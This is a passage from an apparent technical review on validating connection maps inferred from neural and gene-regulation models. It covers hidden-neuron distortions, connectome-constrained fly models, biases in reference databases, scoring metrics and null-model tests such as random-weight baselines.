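Unrecorded neurons create further ambiguity. As well as driving two recorded neurons at once, they can relay signals between them. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived an approximate formula for the effect of these relays:

inferred link from 1 to 2 = true link from 1 to 2 + contributions of all routes from 1 to 2 through unrecorded neurons

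A route's contribution to the inferred link is the product of the strengths of its links and the responsiveness of each neuron along the way. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a strength of 0.5. Neuron 1 also excites an unrecorded neuron with a strength of 0.8, and the unrecorded neuron inhibits neuron 2 with a strength of −0.5. If the unrecorded neuron has a responsiveness of 1, the route through it contributes −0.4, so the inferred link is 0.1. A true link of 0.1 with no unrecorded neuron would give the same result. Brinkman and colleagues also built a three-neuron circuit and a four-neuron circuit in which the inferred link from neuron 1 to neuron 2 changed over time in nearly the same way.

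In a large network, the effect of unrecorded neurons on the inferred links depends on how strong the individual connections are. In simulations with 1,000 neurons, each neuron received input from about 200 others. When the typical connection strength was proportional to 1/200, the unrecorded neurons had almost no effect. When it was proportional to 1/√200, or about 1/14, the inferred links could differ from the true ones by around half the typical strength of a true link. Experiments on cultured neural tissue are more consistent with the stronger connections. When only three of the 1,000 simulated neurons were recorded, links appeared where there was no direct connection, and one purely excitatory link seemed to turn inhibitory after a short time.

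These calculations assume that researchers can measure the inferred links without error, so longer recordings would not remove the distortion. Recording more neurons helps only if the recorded neurons make up a large share of the network. According to the leading term of the formula for strong connections, recording 10% of the neurons instead of 1% reduces the distortion by only about 5%.

Partial recordings can also mislead researchers about the general type of circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, 2024) simulated two circuits that keep a running total of their input. One was a line attractor, in which activity sustains itself through feedback. The other passed its activity along a chain of stages, with no feedback. They fitted a model to 5% of the neurons in each circuit, and both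 models matched the recorded activity excellently, but both were line attractors. The likely reason is that a model with few internal variables can't form a long chain, so it can hold a memory only through feedback. Lueckmann and colleagues found a related mismatch in their simulated zebrafish, where models predicted activity well but had the wrong effective connectivity.

### A model with the wiring of a fly

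Supplying the wiring in advance can reduce the number of possible solutions. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) did this for the parts of the fruit fly's brain that detect motion. Their model contains 64 cell types, repeated across the visual field to make 45,669 neurons with about 1.5 million connections. A connectome determines which neurons are connected and by how many synapses. Data on neurotransmitters and their receptors determine whether a connection excites or inhibits.

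Neurons of the same type share their properties, which leaves 734 numbers to fit. Of these, 65 set how quickly neurons respond and 65 set their resting voltages. (There are 64 types, but one has two compartments and counts twice.) The other 604 set the strength of a single synapse for each connected pair of types. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using recordings of neurons. They then compared the activity of the simulated neurons with the findings of 26 published studies.

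Some visual neurons respond mainly to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer, and experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types. The median prediction of the 50 versions was correct for all 32, and the version that performed best on the task was correct for 30. Guessing would get about 16 right. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion and that their main input neurons do not.

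Because the model was not trained on the recordings, its match with them is much stronger evidence than a match with training data. But some of the success comes from the wiring rather than the fitted numbers. When the researchers kept the wiring and set the 734 numbers at random, the model still predicted preferences for brighter or dimmer light accurately, but predicted sensitivity to direction poorly. The brightness result therefore supports the wiring and its signs, but provides little evidence that training found the right synapse strengths.

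Among the 50 versions, Lappalainen and colleagues found three groups of solutions for T4c neurons, which respond to upward motion in real flies. The neurons preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another and no direction in the third. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group's error was only about 0.4% lower than that of the group with the opposite preference. Two types of input neuron also swapped their preferences for brighter and dimmer light between the upward and downward groups.

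Across all 50 versions, those with lower task error had more realistic direction tuning, with a correlation of 0.60. Lappalainen and colleagues suggested that researchers might use task error to rank the models. *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii, 2026) tested this idea by retraining sets of the models under nominally identical conditions. The retrained models performed similarly on the task, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the tuning of real neurons. Small changes in performance could also reorder the groups, which is unsurprising given gaps as small as 0.4%. Models with lower task error can be more realistic on average even if the lowest error often fails to identify the right solution.

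### The October 2026 stress test

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined how much conclusions about the fly model depend on the method of analysis and the version of the model chosen. The model is useful for this mainly because researchers can switch off any connection and observe the effect. Dhawan switched off each of the 604 classes of connection, one at a time, in the ten versions ranked best by a task-error score supplied with the models, and measured the change in the model's motion estimate for two moving patterns. The results record what every class does on its own in the model, though not in the fly.

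Dhawan used this record to test attribution scores, which estimate the importance of connections from derivatives and take much less computation than 604 separate removals. The result depended on how a connection was switched off. Its signal can be set to zero, or replaced with its average over other video clips, which removes the information about the current clip but preserves the signal's usual level. Zeroing a nearly constant signal can have a large effect, while replacing it with its average changes almost nothing.

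The table below compares the scores with the measured effects. The AUROC measures how well a score separates the 20 most important classes from the other 584. The rank correlation compares the order of all 604 classes and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Attribution method | Score designed for | Compared with the effect of | AUROC | Rank correlation | Top 20 found in the score's top 20 |
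|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | averaging | averaging | 0.970 | 0.872 | about 13 |
| Edge attribution patching | zeroing | averaging | 0.933 | 0.126 | about 10 |
| Integrated gradients | averaging | averaging | 0.947 | 0.475 | about 10 |
| Integrated gradients | zeroing | averaging | 0.918 | 0.065 | about 9 |

Edge attribution patching estimates each effect from the derivatives at the model's normal settings, while integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline to those settings. With either method, a score designed for the wrong intervention still placed most of the important classes near the top, so its AUROC stayed above 0.9, but it ranked the full set of classes almost at random. Classes with negligible effects don't fully explain the poor ranking. When Dhawan kept only classes among the 100 most important, the rank correlation for edge attribution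 patching was still 0.783 with the matching score and 0.132 with the mismatched one.

Ranking individual connections correctly is also not the same as finding a working circuit. Dhawan kept only the highest-ranked classes, set the rest to zero and checked whether the model still gave roughly the same motion estimates on at least six of eight clips. Passing this test typically required 320 of the 604 classes, even when the ranking came from the measured effects. With the ranking from edge attribution patching, it typically required all 604.

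Dhawan then searched all 50 versions for small sets of cell types that could preserve the tuning of the T4 and T5 neurons. The search began with 21 types, including the light-sensing cells and the T4 and T5 neurons themselves, and added the most helpful type at each step. A set passed if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes kept a similar preferred direction and at least half of their original selectivity. The search succeeded within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 versions. The cell type Mi1 appeared in all 25 successful sets, but much of the rest varied. Suitable sets may still exist for the other 25 versions, because adding one type at a time can miss types that help only in combination.

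The size of the circuit also depended on whether it was measured in cell types or classes of connection. In six of the ten best-ranked versions, the search succeeded after adding between four and nine cell types. These brought in between 71 and 164 classes of connection, but Dhawan could remove all but 13 to 31 of them and still pass the test. The test was also fairly lenient. Only two of the six sets of cell types still passed when Dhawan also required the strength of the neurons' responses to direction to stay between half and twice its original value.

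Neuroscientists have identified a motion pathway in the fly, which corresponds to 32 cell types in the model. Before the test, Dhawan predicted that these types alone would pass the tuning criterion in at least seven of the ten best-ranked versions. They passed in one of those ten, and in four of all 50 versions. In 35 of the 50, however, they did better than all 20 random sets of 32 cell types. The known pathway is therefore relevant to most versions but rarely sufficient. A researcher who had trained only one model, and happened to get one of the four that passed, might have reported that the model had learned the fly's circuit.

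Switching off the output of the T4 and T5 neurons also affected the versions differently. Forty of the 50 versions reproduced their original estimates on at most two of the eight clips, while two versions still did so on six. This intervention also removes eight of the 34 cell types that supply the final motion estimate, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the circuit relies on T4 and T5. Dhawan found no detectable link between the models' task error and either this result or the success of the cell-type search, so choosing the most accurate version would not have resolved the differences.

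These tests mostly compare each version with its own normal behaviour. When the 50 versions were compared with real flies, 190 of their 400 preferred directions were within 45 degrees of the correct one. Random directions would give about 100. In the ten best-ranked versions, 51 of 80 were that close. This fits Lappalainen and colleagues' finding that better models tend to be more realistic, but many individual neurons still have the wrong tuning.

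Dhawan also trained ordinary image-processing networks, without the fly's wiring, on the same task. To flies, a pattern that changes contrast at every step can seem to move backward. Many versions of the fly model reproduced this illusion at some speeds, but so did the ordinary networks, so reproducing it is not evidence that the fly's wiring is responsible for it. Neither kind of network reproduced another known effect, in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of brightness. The two kinds also differ in many ways besides wiring, so isolating the wiring's contribution would require rewired versions of the fly model itself.

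Dhawan concludes that a claim about mechanism based on one trained model applies to only one of a set of possible solutions. Researchers can check for other solutions by training replicate networks, which are copies of a model that start from different random weights. Others have done this for P-NET and DTox, two models whose connections are based on databases of biological pathways. Agreement among the copies does not prove that their shared solution is correct. In the example of genes A and B, the penalty on squared weights would lead every copy to the same wrong answer.

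### How extra measurements narrow the possibilities

Wiring data constrain a model most when there are few connections. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this by building networks that recognise handwritten digits and treating them as the real system. They then trained new networks with the same wiring but unknown connection strengths, and compared the activity of corresponding neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. Supplying noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every connection density.

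Recordings from a few neurons can narrow the possibilities further. In the fly model, keeping only the versions in which T4c neurons prefer upward motion was enough to give the correct brightness preferences for the two types of input neuron that differed between the groups.

In the conference poster *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this effect. They simulated a "teacher" network in place of a real nervous system and gave a "student" network the teacher's wiring, but not the properties of its individual neurons. They then trained the student to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons. Two of the teachers used real connectomes, one from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and one from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

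Given the wiring and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The number of recorded neurons required depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on how many neurons it had. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record next. Without the wiring, the student failed to predict the unrecorded activity. Most researchers who extract a connection map from a trained model also lack the wiring, since it is what they are trying to find.

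## Scoring a map against incomplete knowledge

When the true connections are unknown, researchers score a map against a reference set of connections recorded in their field, so the score depends on both the map and the reference. One reference for human gene regulation can be more than 100 times as large as another, mainly because their makers accept different kinds of evidence.

### How references are made

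TRRUST is a database of regulators and the genes they control. To build it, Han, Shim and colleagues (*TRRUST*, 2015) used a program to search 7.7 million abstracts on human biology for sentences that name a regulator and at least one other gene. The program found 57,360. Curators read 23,409 of these and recorded 8,015 edges. They accepted a sentence if it described the regulator as controlling the gene, or if it reported that changing the regulator's activity changes the gene's, that the regulator binds next to the gene, or that damaging the binding site changes the gene's activity. A TRRUST edge can therefore stand for physical binding or for an effect on the gene's activity. *TRRUST v2* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2018) extended the list to 8,444 human edges from 6,562 papers.

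Garcia-Alonso, Holland and colleagues, in *Benchmark and integration of resources for the estimation of human transcription factor*, built DoRothEA by combining curated databases (including TRRUST) with experiments that locate regulators on DNA, binding sites predicted from the DNA sequence, and links inferred from gene activity in human tissues. Only one of these four kinds of evidence supported 96.3% of the edges, while all four supported 56 edges. DoRothEA grades its edges from A to E, where E means that only a computational prediction supports the edge. Agreement with DoRothEA can therefore mean different things depending on which grades a researcher included.

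The edges in STRING are "functional associations" between proteins, meaning that two proteins contribute to a common function but need not physically touch. *The STRING database in 2025* (Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues, 2024) lists seven kinds of evidence, among them laboratory experiments, similar activity patterns and how often papers mention two proteins together. STRING converts most of this evidence into a score between 0 and 1 by checking how often pairs with similar evidence share a pathway diagram in KEGG, a collection compiled by experts. KEGG also supplies edges directly, so expert opinion serves as both evidence and the standard for judging other evidence.

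The number of edges in STRING depends on the score cutoff. *Analysis of Gene Interaction Graphs as Prior Knowledge for Machine Learning Models* (Bertin, Hashir and colleagues, 2019) used all 5.7 million human edges. *TOPAS, a network-based approach to detect disease modules in a top-down fashion* used a later version and kept only the roughly 180,000 edges scoring at least 0.8.

| Reference | Edges | Items | Share of possible pairs recorded |
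|---|---|---|---|
| TRRUST v2, human | 8,444 | 800 regulators, 2,521 genes | 0.4% |
| DoRothEA, normal tissue | 1,077,121 | 1,402 regulators, 26,984 genes | 2.8% |
| STRING, all human edges | 5,703,510 | 18,851 genes | 3.2% |
| STRING, high scores only | 180,391 | 14,221 proteins | 0.2% |

A connectome has few gaps because anatomists trace all the neurons in a piece of tissue in the same way, but it records contacts between neurons rather than their effects on each other. Experts who draw a causal graph of a few dozen variables can consider every pair, so a missing edge means they believe there is no direct link. They can be wrong about the edges they draw and the ones they leave out.

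### Missing edges

An edge may be missing from TRRUST only because nobody has read the sentence that reports it. Its curators started with the most promising sentences and stopped when the yield fell. For mouse genes, 27–30% of the first 15,000 sentences contained an edge, but the share then dropped to 16% and later to 10%. About half of the human candidate sentences remained unread in the second version.

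Chu, Morin and colleagues (2021), in *Experiment level curation of transcriptional regulatory interactions in neurodevelopment*, measured the gaps in existing databases by examining 1,310 papers, mostly on regulators involved in brain development. They recorded 1,499 edges. TRRUST had only 40% of these, and 775 appeared in no other database they checked. They estimated from the yield per paper that the remaining 20,000 or so candidate papers contain more than 22,000 further edges. Some of those edges are already in a database, because about two thirds of the candidate papers came from existing databases. But the estimate leaves out every true edge that nobody has tested.

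A recorded edge can also be irrelevant to the cells in question. Chu and colleagues compared 56 recorded targets of the regulator PAX6 with results from an experiment on mouse embryos that lacked a working copy of it. In the forebrain, 13 of the 18 targets that earlier researchers had established in the nervous system changed activity. Only 2 of the 16 targets from other settings, mostly cell lines, did. A perfect map of the embryonic forebrain could therefore lose points for omitting edges that exist only in other cells.

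References rarely record that a link is absent. Chu and colleagues noted every negative result they came across and found 11. They suspect that researchers seldom publish such results. So when a reference doesn't list a pair, almost always either nobody has tested it or the compilers haven't read the study that did. The usual scores still count a predicted link between the pair as wrong.

### More edges for well-studied items

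The gaps tend to fall on less-studied regulators, which makes them harder to correct for than random gaps would be. Chu and colleagues found no candidate papers for 749 regulators, about a third of the total, while 316 regulators accounted for 90% of the papers in earlier databases. The number of candidate papers for a regulator closely followed its overall number of papers (rank correlation 0.86). Even TBR1, which researchers have linked to autism and intellectual disability, had only eight candidate papers.

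Researchers also choose which targets to test. Chu and colleagues' network has over 77,000 routes from one gene to another, compared with an average of about 55,000 in randomised versions. They attribute the excess to researchers testing genes they already suspect are related. The excess is weaker evidence of bias than Chu and colleagues take it to be, because real regulation may also be tightly connected.

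Protein interactions show the same pattern, although its strength varies. *Systematic analysis of the gerontome reveals links between aging and age-related diseases* reports a rank correlation of 0.67 between the number of publications on a gene and its number of recorded interactions. In *Centrality of drug targets in protein networks*, publication counts explain only 3–20% of the variation in how central a protein is, depending on the database and the measure. *PhenoRank* reports a median of 59 publications for disease genes and 13 for other genes. Better-studied genes have more recorded interactions in all its datasets, but the gap is much smaller in the one that did not come from hypothesis-driven research.

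Testing a protein more often can even create false edges. In many experiments, researchers use one protein as bait and look for everything that sticks to it. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.57 between how often a protein had served as bait and its number of recorded partners. They then simulated the process for 16,777 proteins with no true interactions, using a false positive rate of 1 in 1,700 and the real frequencies of bait use. At that rate, each use of a bait produces about 10 false partners, so a protein used as bait 50 times would collect nearly 500. Like the real databases, the simulated one had a few proteins with very many partners and many with few.

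Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, predicted hidden edges using only the number of edges each item has. This worked very well when the hidden edges came from the same network, but failed when they used a literature-based network to predict a systematically measured one. They ran this test on protein interactions and on gene regulation, with TRRUST as one of the literature networks. A model can thus score well on a literature-based reference by favouring items that have many edges there, without correctly identifying which of them are connected to each other.

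Biases in laboratory methods can have a similar effect. According to *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements reveals differences*, one common technique tends to detect interactions between abundant proteins. A gene model that gives high scores to very active genes could agree with such data for that reason alone.

### References built from similar data

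Some references contain the same patterns that gene models learn from. The tissue-based part of DoRothEA comes from a program that infers regulation from gene activity. In the 2019 version of STRING that Bertin and colleagues used, the graph based on similar activity patterns had 2.9 million edges, about half as many as the full graph. For version 12.5, Szklarczyk and colleagues are adding networks computed from the cellxgene atlas, a public collection of single-cell data that also supplied scGPT's training cells. A model that had learned only which genes' activity rises and falls together would agree with these edges, so the agreement would be weak evidence of regulation.

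Szklarczyk and colleagues describe this part of STRING as free from study bias because it comes from raw measurements, not papers. This is an advantage for many uses, but the part of STRING least affected by study bias is also the most circular for checking a gene model. Users can switch off individual kinds of evidence in STRING and restrict DoRothEA to its better grades, but then they rely more on the literature.

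Using several references does not necessarily help either, because they reuse each other's edges. Müller-Dott, Tsirvouli and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the coverage of regulons from high-confidence prior knowledge for accurate estimation*, assembled CollecTRI, a collection of 43,175 edges for 1,186 regulators. Its sources include the A-grade edges of DoRothEA and the edges that Chu and colleagues collected, so agreement with all three is not three separate confirmations. CollecTRI also labels each edge as activating or repressing. Its makers entered "activating" where they had no information, and their counts imply that they did this for about half of the edges, so a map that matches those labels may only be matching the default.

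### What the scores measure

Suppose a map scores every pairing of 50 regulators with 1,000 genes, or 50,000 pairs. The reference records 500 of these pairs, or 1%. A researcher takes the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs and finds 50 recorded edges among them.

- Precision among the top K is the share of the K highest-scoring pairs that the reference records. Here it is 50 / 1,000 = 5%, five times the base rate of 1%.
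- Recall is the share of all recorded edges that appear in the top K, here 50 / 500 = 10%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 0.067.

All three depend on K. With 500 recorded edges, the precision of a list of 1,000 cannot exceed 50%, and the recall of a list of 100 cannot exceed 20%. All three also ignore the order of pairs within the list and any pairs ranked below it.

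The AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) both use the full ranking. The AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision at each recorded edge in the ranking. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 for any reference, but an AUPRC equal to the share of pairs that are recorded, which is 0.01 here.

Two maps can have the same number of recorded edges in their top 1,000 pairs and very different AUROCs. Both maps below have 50 of the 500 recorded edges there. In map 1, the other 450 are scattered at random through the remaining 49,000 pairs. In map 2, all 500 are spread evenly over the top 10,000 pairs.

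| Score | Map 1 | Map 2 | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, top 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Recall, top 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| F1, top 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.013 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

Map 2 has a high AUROC of 0.90, but 19 of every 20 pairs at the top of its ranking are unrecorded. This is possible because the AUROC measures how often a map ranks recorded edges above unrecorded pairs, and most of the huge number of unrecorded pairs are ones no researcher would ever look at. Map 1's short list is five times better than chance despite its low AUROC. The AUPRC reflects the scarcity of edges, but its value means little without the base rate. Random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.03 against all of STRING and 0.002 against its high-scoring edges.

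AUROC and F1 can also move in opposite directions on real data. When Kendiukhov computed scGPT's attention maps from 3,000 cells instead of 200, AUROC against TRRUST rose from 0.86 to 0.93, while F1 mostly fell.

Researchers can change the base rate, and therefore the scores, by choosing which pairs to count. TRRUST records links for 0.4% of the possible pairs between its regulators and its target genes. If a researcher includes all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes as possible targets, the share falls to about 0.05%, and any predicted link to a gene that TRRUST does not cover counts as wrong. A map that gives low scores to obscure genes would then get a higher AUROC without being any better at identifying real links.

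### Correcting for the gaps

If the reference in the example holds a random fifth of the true edges, there are 2,500 true edges, and the 50 recorded ones in the top 1,000 imply about 250 true ones there. Real precision is then about 25%, compared with the measured 5%. The real base rate is also five times higher, at 5%, so the map is still five times better than chance. Recall is still about 10%. Random gaps in the reference therefore lower measured precision but barely affect recall or the comparison with chance.

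The correction fails if the reference favours certain regulators. Suppose 10 of the 50 regulators are well studied, and that true edges are equally common in both groups:

| | 10 well-studied regulators | 40 other regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| True edges | 500 | 2,000 |
| Recorded edges | 400 | 100 |
| Share of true edges recorded | 80% | 5% |

The reference still holds a fifth of the true edges overall. But if the model's top 1,000 pairs all involve well-studied regulators, the 50 recorded edges among them correspond to only about 63 true ones. Real precision is then about 6%, barely above the 5% expected from picking pairs at random. The map looked five times better than chance almost entirely because it favoured regulators with many recorded edges.

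The estimated precision can also be too low. If the top 1,000 pairs all involved the less-studied regulators, 50 recorded edges would correspond to 1,000 true ones, so every pair in the list would be a true edge. A measured precision of 5% could therefore come from a nearly useless map or a flawless one, even when the researcher knows exactly what share of the true edges the reference contains. Scoring each regulator separately, or at least separating well-studied from less-studied regulators, would show where the recorded edges in the list come from, but not how complete the reference is for each group.

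### Residue contacts in proteins

Structural biology has a much better reference. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Two residues are in contact if they end up close together, commonly defined as within 0.8 nanometres. Once a laboratory has solved a protein's structure, it knows where most of the residues are and can classify nearly every pair as a contact or not. Some proteins are better studied than others, but within a solved structure, the set of classified pairs does not depend on which pairs researchers chose to test.

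Protein language models are transformers that learn to fill in missing residues, typically from sequences alone, so solved structures provide an independent check. Residues in contact often change together during evolution, so information about contacts can help the models predict missing residues. The attention patterns of some heads closely match these contacts. A simple regression that combines the heads, fitted to a few solved structures, can predict contacts in other proteins about as well as established statistical methods that compare many related sequences. A newer method, similar to computing a Jacobian, changes one residue at a time and records how the model's predictions for the other residues change. It also recovers contacts, without being fitted to structures.

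Researchers usually score protein contact maps by precision among the top L pairs of residues, where L is the length of the protein, and often count only pairs whose residues are far apart along the chain. For a protein of 200 residues, this means the top 200 of 19,900 possible pairs. If 80 of them are contacts in the solved structure, precision is 40% and the other 120 are mostly errors. A few may be real contacts that occur only when the protein changes shape or two copies bind to each other, but further structures of the protein can often show whether they are.

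These results show that a transformer's attention can contain real connections, but not that attention in gene models does, because the data and the kind of connection are different. With genes, nobody can look up whether the other 120 pairs are connected, either.

### Error or discovery?

In the gene example, 950 of the top 1,000 pairs are unrecorded. These could be errors or new predictions. If the map's makers count recorded pairs as confirmation and unrecorded pairs as discoveries, no result can count against the map.

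New experiments could show whether the gaps in the reference are random or the map merely favours well-studied regulators, as in the table above. If the gaps are random, about 200 of the 950 unrecorded pairs are true edges, so testing 40 of them, chosen at random, should confirm about eight. If the map merely favours well-studied regulators, only about 13 of the 950 are true, and 40 tests would usually confirm none or one. The experiments should also include lower-scoring pairs with the same regulators, because a lenient test, or regulators that affect many genes, could also produce confirmations.

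The choice of experiment also matters, because each kind has a weakness. Chu and colleagues looked for three kinds of experiment: changing the regulator and measuring the gene, checking whether the regulator binds near the gene, and attaching the binding region to an artificial gene to see whether the regulator controls it. Changing the regulator can also affect genes indirectly, a regulator can bind near a gene without affecting it, and an artificial gene lacks the real gene's natural surroundings. Only 27% of their edges had support from all three. Most of the experiments also used cell lines, whereas a fair test of a map would use the type of cell the map describes.

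It takes less work to wait for the next version of the reference and check whether it includes the predicted edges. However, the second version of TRRUST had only 429 more human edges than the first, so this check would settle few predictions. The new edges would also not be a random sample. *Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies* found that researchers are more likely to return to proteins that others have already studied often. A map that favours well-studied items would therefore tend to seem better at predicting new edges than it is.

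## How much agreement arises by chance

A connection map with no information about the real system will still match some recorded edges by chance, and chance results can look convincing. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels (small volumes of the scan) for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. Sixteen voxels passed the test, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

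At the threshold of p < 0.001, a voxel with no real response would pass less than once in 1,000 tests, so about eight voxels should pass by luck in 8,064 tests. These false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise and standard processing blurs the image. Bennett and colleagues then applied two corrections for the number of tests. One limits the chance of any false positive in the whole scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No voxel passed with either correction, even at relaxed thresholds. In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* had made such a correction.

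Connection maps can involve far more comparisons. In a table of 5.6 million scores like Ota's, about 5,600 would pass a threshold of p < 0.001 even if no genes were connected. The usual corrections deal with this only if researchers know what chance would produce in a single test, which is harder to work out for a neural network than it was for the dead fish.

### A language model with random weights

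Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, extended the salmon study's lesson to AI. They gave random weights to BERT, a transformer for analysing text, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. For each sentence, they averaged the model's internal numbers into one list. Several principal components, the main directions in which these lists varied, were correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the lists, also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

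The probe's success probably wasn't luck. A random network turns words into arbitrary numbers, but the numbers are similar each time the same word appears, so they still contain information about which words were in the sentence. If "terrible" appears mostly in negative reviews, a probe can learn to detect that word. The information comes from the sentences and their labels, and correcting for the number of tests would not remove it.

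Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with random copies of itself instead of with guessing. Researchers first choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a map's agreement with a reference, and compute it for the trained network. They then give new random weights to N copies, repeat the whole analysis on each, and count the number of copies, b, that score at least as high as the trained network:

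p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

Suppose a trained network's map has an AUROC of 0.62, and 7 of 199 random copies reach 0.62 or more. Then p is (7 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 0.04. We add 1 to both counts because the trained network is itself one of the 200 candidates. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would come first one time in 200. Without the added 1s, a network that scored higher than every copy would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of copies can justify.

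The p-value does not measure how much training contributed. The map's AUROC of 0.62 is 0.12 above guessing, but if the random copies in this example average 0.58, training added only 0.04.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe, using 20 random copies for each. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third probe predicted places' locations from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random copies of this model kept the trained lists of numbers that represent input words, but the trained model's final layers still did better.

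The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it may seem. With 20 random copies, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single copy that matches the trained network pushes p above 0.05. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers. Correcting for testing all 12 layers would require a p-value of about 0.004, and therefore at least 239 copies.

### What each null model can refute

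This kind of random copy is called a null model, and it shows how much agreement arises without the claimed cause. The table lists four common kinds, roughly in order of strictness, which depends on how much they leave unchanged.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it scrambles | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Number of items and edges | Which items have edges, and with whom | The map matches the reference better than an arbitrary list of the same length |
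| Degree-preserving rewiring | Also each item's number of incoming and outgoing edges | Who is connected to whom | The map identifies the right partners, not just the items with many edges |
| Randomised weights | Architecture, input data and read-out method | Everything the model learned | The agreement comes from training |
| Shuffled labels | Also the training procedure | Which answer belongs to which example | The agreement comes from the real relationship between inputs and answers |

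The order is only rough, because the first two scramble a graph and the last two scramble a model, and a map can pass one kind of test and fail the other. If a gene model learns which regulators have many targets, but not which targets they are, its map will agree with the real reference more than the maps of random copies do, but no more than it agrees with rewired references.

Shuffling labels takes the most computing, since each shuffled copy needs its own training run. Many gene models have no separate labels to shuffle, because they learn by filling in hidden gene activity. The nearest equivalent is to shuffle each gene's measurements among the cells before training. This keeps the gene's typical activity but removes its associations with other genes.

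The choice between the first two null models can decide the result. In the earlier example of 50 regulators and 1,000 genes, 10 well-studied regulators accounted for 400 of the 500 recorded edges. They also accounted for all of the map's top 1,000 pairs, 50 of which were recorded. In a random graph with 500 edges, about 10 of those 1,000 pairs would be edges by chance, so 50 looks far higher than chance. If rewiring keeps each regulator's number of edges, the 10 regulators still have 400 edges among their 10,000 pairs, and about 40 of the top 1,000 pairs would match by chance. At least 50 would match about one time in 20, assuming that the genes have similar numbers of recorded edges.

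### Rewiring by swapping edges

The usual way to produce a degree-preserving graph is to swap the endpoints of existing edges:

1. Pick two edges at random, a → b and c → d.
2. Replace them with a → d and c → b.
3. Undo the swap if either new edge already exists or connects an item to itself.
4. Repeat many times.

Only the partners change: items a and c each keep the same number of outgoing edges, and b and d each keep the same number of incoming edges.

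Too few swaps leave the graph close to the original. Each swap moves two edges, but random selection picks some edges repeatedly and misses others. With one swap for every two edges, about 37% of the edges would never move. Moving 99% of them takes about 2.3 swaps per edge, but the graph may still not be thoroughly mixed, because many edges will have moved only a few times.

Some graphs also allow few swaps. If a regulator has an edge to every gene, swapping any of its edges would duplicate one it already has, so its edges appear in every rewired graph. A map scores the same on those edges against the real reference as against the rewired graphs, however well it identified them.

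### Testing the fly's wiring

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) used null models to test whether real wiring helps the fly model described earlier to learn. The null models had as many neurons, connections and adjustable numbers as the original. Each network received 12 clips of a moving edge as input and had to output the direction of motion. Dhiman measured the error (the loss), the average activity of the neurons and the running time after five and ten training steps.

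The first comparison was between a network with real wiring and one with random wiring, both starting from weights already trained on the connectome. After five steps, the network with real wiring had a loss of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random one. Its neurons were also much less active (0.656 against 1.861), and it ran faster. A researcher might have concluded from these results that evolution had found an efficient circuit.

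But the starting weights suited the real wiring, so the random network began at a disadvantage. Dhiman then started both networks from the same random weights, and later replaced the random wiring with a degree-preserving version of the connectome. The table shows the comparison network's result minus the connectome's, so a positive number means the connectome did better.

| Starting weights | Comparison wiring | Steps | Loss | Activity | Time (seconds) |
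|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on connectome | Random | 5 | 0.184 | 1.206 | 57 |
| Trained on connectome | Random | 10 | 0.058 | 0.640 | 99 |
| Same random weights | Random | 5 | −0.002 | 0.032 | 58 |
| Same random weights | Random | 10 | −0.002 | 0.020 | 370 |
| Same random weights | Degree-preserving | 5 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 8 |
| Same random weights | Degree-preserving | 10 | −0.002 | −0.009 | 4 |

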